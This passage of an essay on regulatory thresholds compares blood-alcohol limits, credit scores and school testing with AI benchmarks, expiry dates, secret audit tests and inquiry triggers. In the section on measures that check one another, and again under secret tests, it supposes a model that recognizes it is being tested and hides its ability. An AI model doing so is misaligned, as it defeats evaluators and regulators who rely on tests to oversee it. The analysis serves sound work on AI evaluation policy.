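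expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those for hateful content. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in real conversations, so despite the similar refusal rates, the model would comply with about six times as many hateful requests as self-harm requests. This estimate is a modest version of the crash data. It works for common harms but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no cases to count.

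The blood-alcohol limit is also a reminder that the histories of credit scores, school tests, risk scores and deficit limits are a biased sample, well documented because people fought over them. Few people write books about the maximum load of a lift or the permitted amount of lead in tap water, so the famous disputes don't show what share of numerical limits fail.

### Expiry dates

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that any measure will decay under enough pressure, and that rules should allow for this from the start. The blood-alcohol limit suggests that some measures don't, but AI benchmarks do decay quickly. Gasser and colleagues propose that a benchmark should lose its official standing unless someone periodically shows that it still measures what it is meant to. Warning signs include a sudden rush of top scores, shrinking differences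 between the best models, and gains that don't appear in real use.

An expiry date is meant to stop numbers from staying in force after their meaning has changed, as is happening with the compute thresholds in AI laws. Illinois kept its parole predictions reasonably accurate by updating the table every year, and yearly reviews of the federal prison score PATTERN exposed serious mistakes. No Child Left Behind also had a revision date, but Congress missed it by eight years and the old targets stayed in force. The rule for what happens at the deadline therefore matters more than the deadline. If the limit lapses, companies that dislike it will try to delay its renewal. A safer rule would keep the existing duties and require officials to examine each new model individually until they approve a new test.

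AI tests would need to be replaced often. If a test's hardest tasks are eight times as long as the best model's time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model will complete half of those tasks after three doublings, or about eleven months. Replacing a test that often is expensive, and it breaks comparisons with earlier results, as METR found when new tasks raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55 per cent. Testing some models on both versions keeps the results comparable but costs more.

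### Measures that check one another

Several measures are harder for a company to distort than one, especially if improving one makes another worse. In Gasser and colleagues' example, an employer using hiring software might track how well it picks good workers, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold for new kinds of applicant. They would keep these figures separate because a combined score hides the conflicts between them. They also want several evaluators with different incentives. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008 had similar incentives because the sellers paid all of them, so a second rating gave little protection.

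The benefit depends on whether the measures fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of three tests misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the model recognizes all three as tests and hides its ability, then

chance that all three miss it = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%.

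A fourth test of the same kind would barely help. Observing the model in ordinary use might help, because that evidence could be wrong for different reasons than the tests.

More measures also mean more false alarms. If three independent tests each wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless models and any one flag counts as a failure, about 27 per cent of harmless models will fail. Schools with many groups of pupils had this problem under No Child Left Behind, because a school failed if it missed any one target.

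People can also ignore a warning from a measure they trust less. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instrument used to check the mirror was wrongly assembled. Gasser and colleagues blame the lack of an effective independent check, but the official inquiry found that two simpler instruments had revealed the error before launch and that the contractor had dismissed their readings as less accurate.

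### Tests kept secret

An unpublished audit test is the best remedy for contamination and coaching, and it has the strongest record of any safeguard here. National tests such as NAEP and the retests in Chicago revealed score inflation that was not visible in official results. A public institute could do the same for AI by keeping a set of tasks that no developer has seen and comparing models' scores on it with their scores on the published version.

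Keeping test questions secret helps less with other failures. A model may recognize that it is being tested even if the test is unfamiliar, and secret questions become too easy as models improve, much as public ones do. Outsiders also can't check whether the hidden questions are fair, so they have to trust whoever writes them. Running the test on a company's computers may reveal the questions to the company, so the institute needs either new questions each time or its own secure copy of the model.

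Unlike NAEP, a secret test that could halt a product would soon come under the same pressure as a public one, so its results should be used first to judge whether the official test is still reliable. If a company's models did much better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones, the regulator would stop accepting the published score as evidence and look for a replacement.

### Bands instead of a single line

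Sorting scores into bands often creates more points where a tiny difference in score has large consequences, although bands are meant to soften this effect. Freddie Mac used three levels of scrutiny for mortgages, and defaults rose abruptly just above credit scores of both 620 and 660. Bands help only if the consequences in neighbouring bands are similar or also depend on other evidence.

German drink-driving law combines fixed alcohol limits with a court's judgment of how the person drove. A driver with a blood alcohol level of about 0.05 per cent usually gets a fine and a short ban, while one with 0.11 per cent commits a crime however well they were driving. From 0.03 per cent, a driver can also face criminal charges if there are signs of impairment, such as swerving.

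For AI, the bands would have to be very wide. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so with boundaries at 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours the model could have belonged in any of the five bands. Some consequences can increase gradually, such as the share of computing power a company must spend on safety research, but others are all-or-nothing, such as whether a company may publish a model's weights. Graduated rules are also more complicated, which gives lobbyists more details to bargain over.

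### A threshold that starts an inquiry

A score that is too rough to justify a penalty may still be good enough to decide whom to investigate. In Atlanta, investigators used a scan of answer sheets to decide where to look, and they found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. An automatic penalty based on the scan would also have punished the other 12 schools and given investigators no reason to find out who was responsible. A roadside breath test works similarly when a driver who fails it has to take a more accurate one at the police station.

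Inquiries have failed when the people in charge had little power or desire to find anything. Many lenders rejected borrowers with credit scores below 620 instead of reviewing them carefully, as Freddie Mac had asked, and in 2003 European finance ministers chose not to penalize France and Germany for breaking the deficit limit. Eurostat's inspections improved after it gained the power to examine government accounts itself. An AI regulator would need similar access to unreleased models and internal records, and enough staff to use it. Otherwise, it would mostly rely on safety cases written by the company it was investigating.

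The main drawback is the time an inquiry takes. If it takes three months and the company can use its model freely in the meantime, the finding may come too late to matter. If the company has to wait, a threshold that only starts an inquiry still delays harmless models by three months. A law could limit the harm from delay by holding back only the uses that would be hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights or letting the model train its successor, while customers keep using the company's older models.
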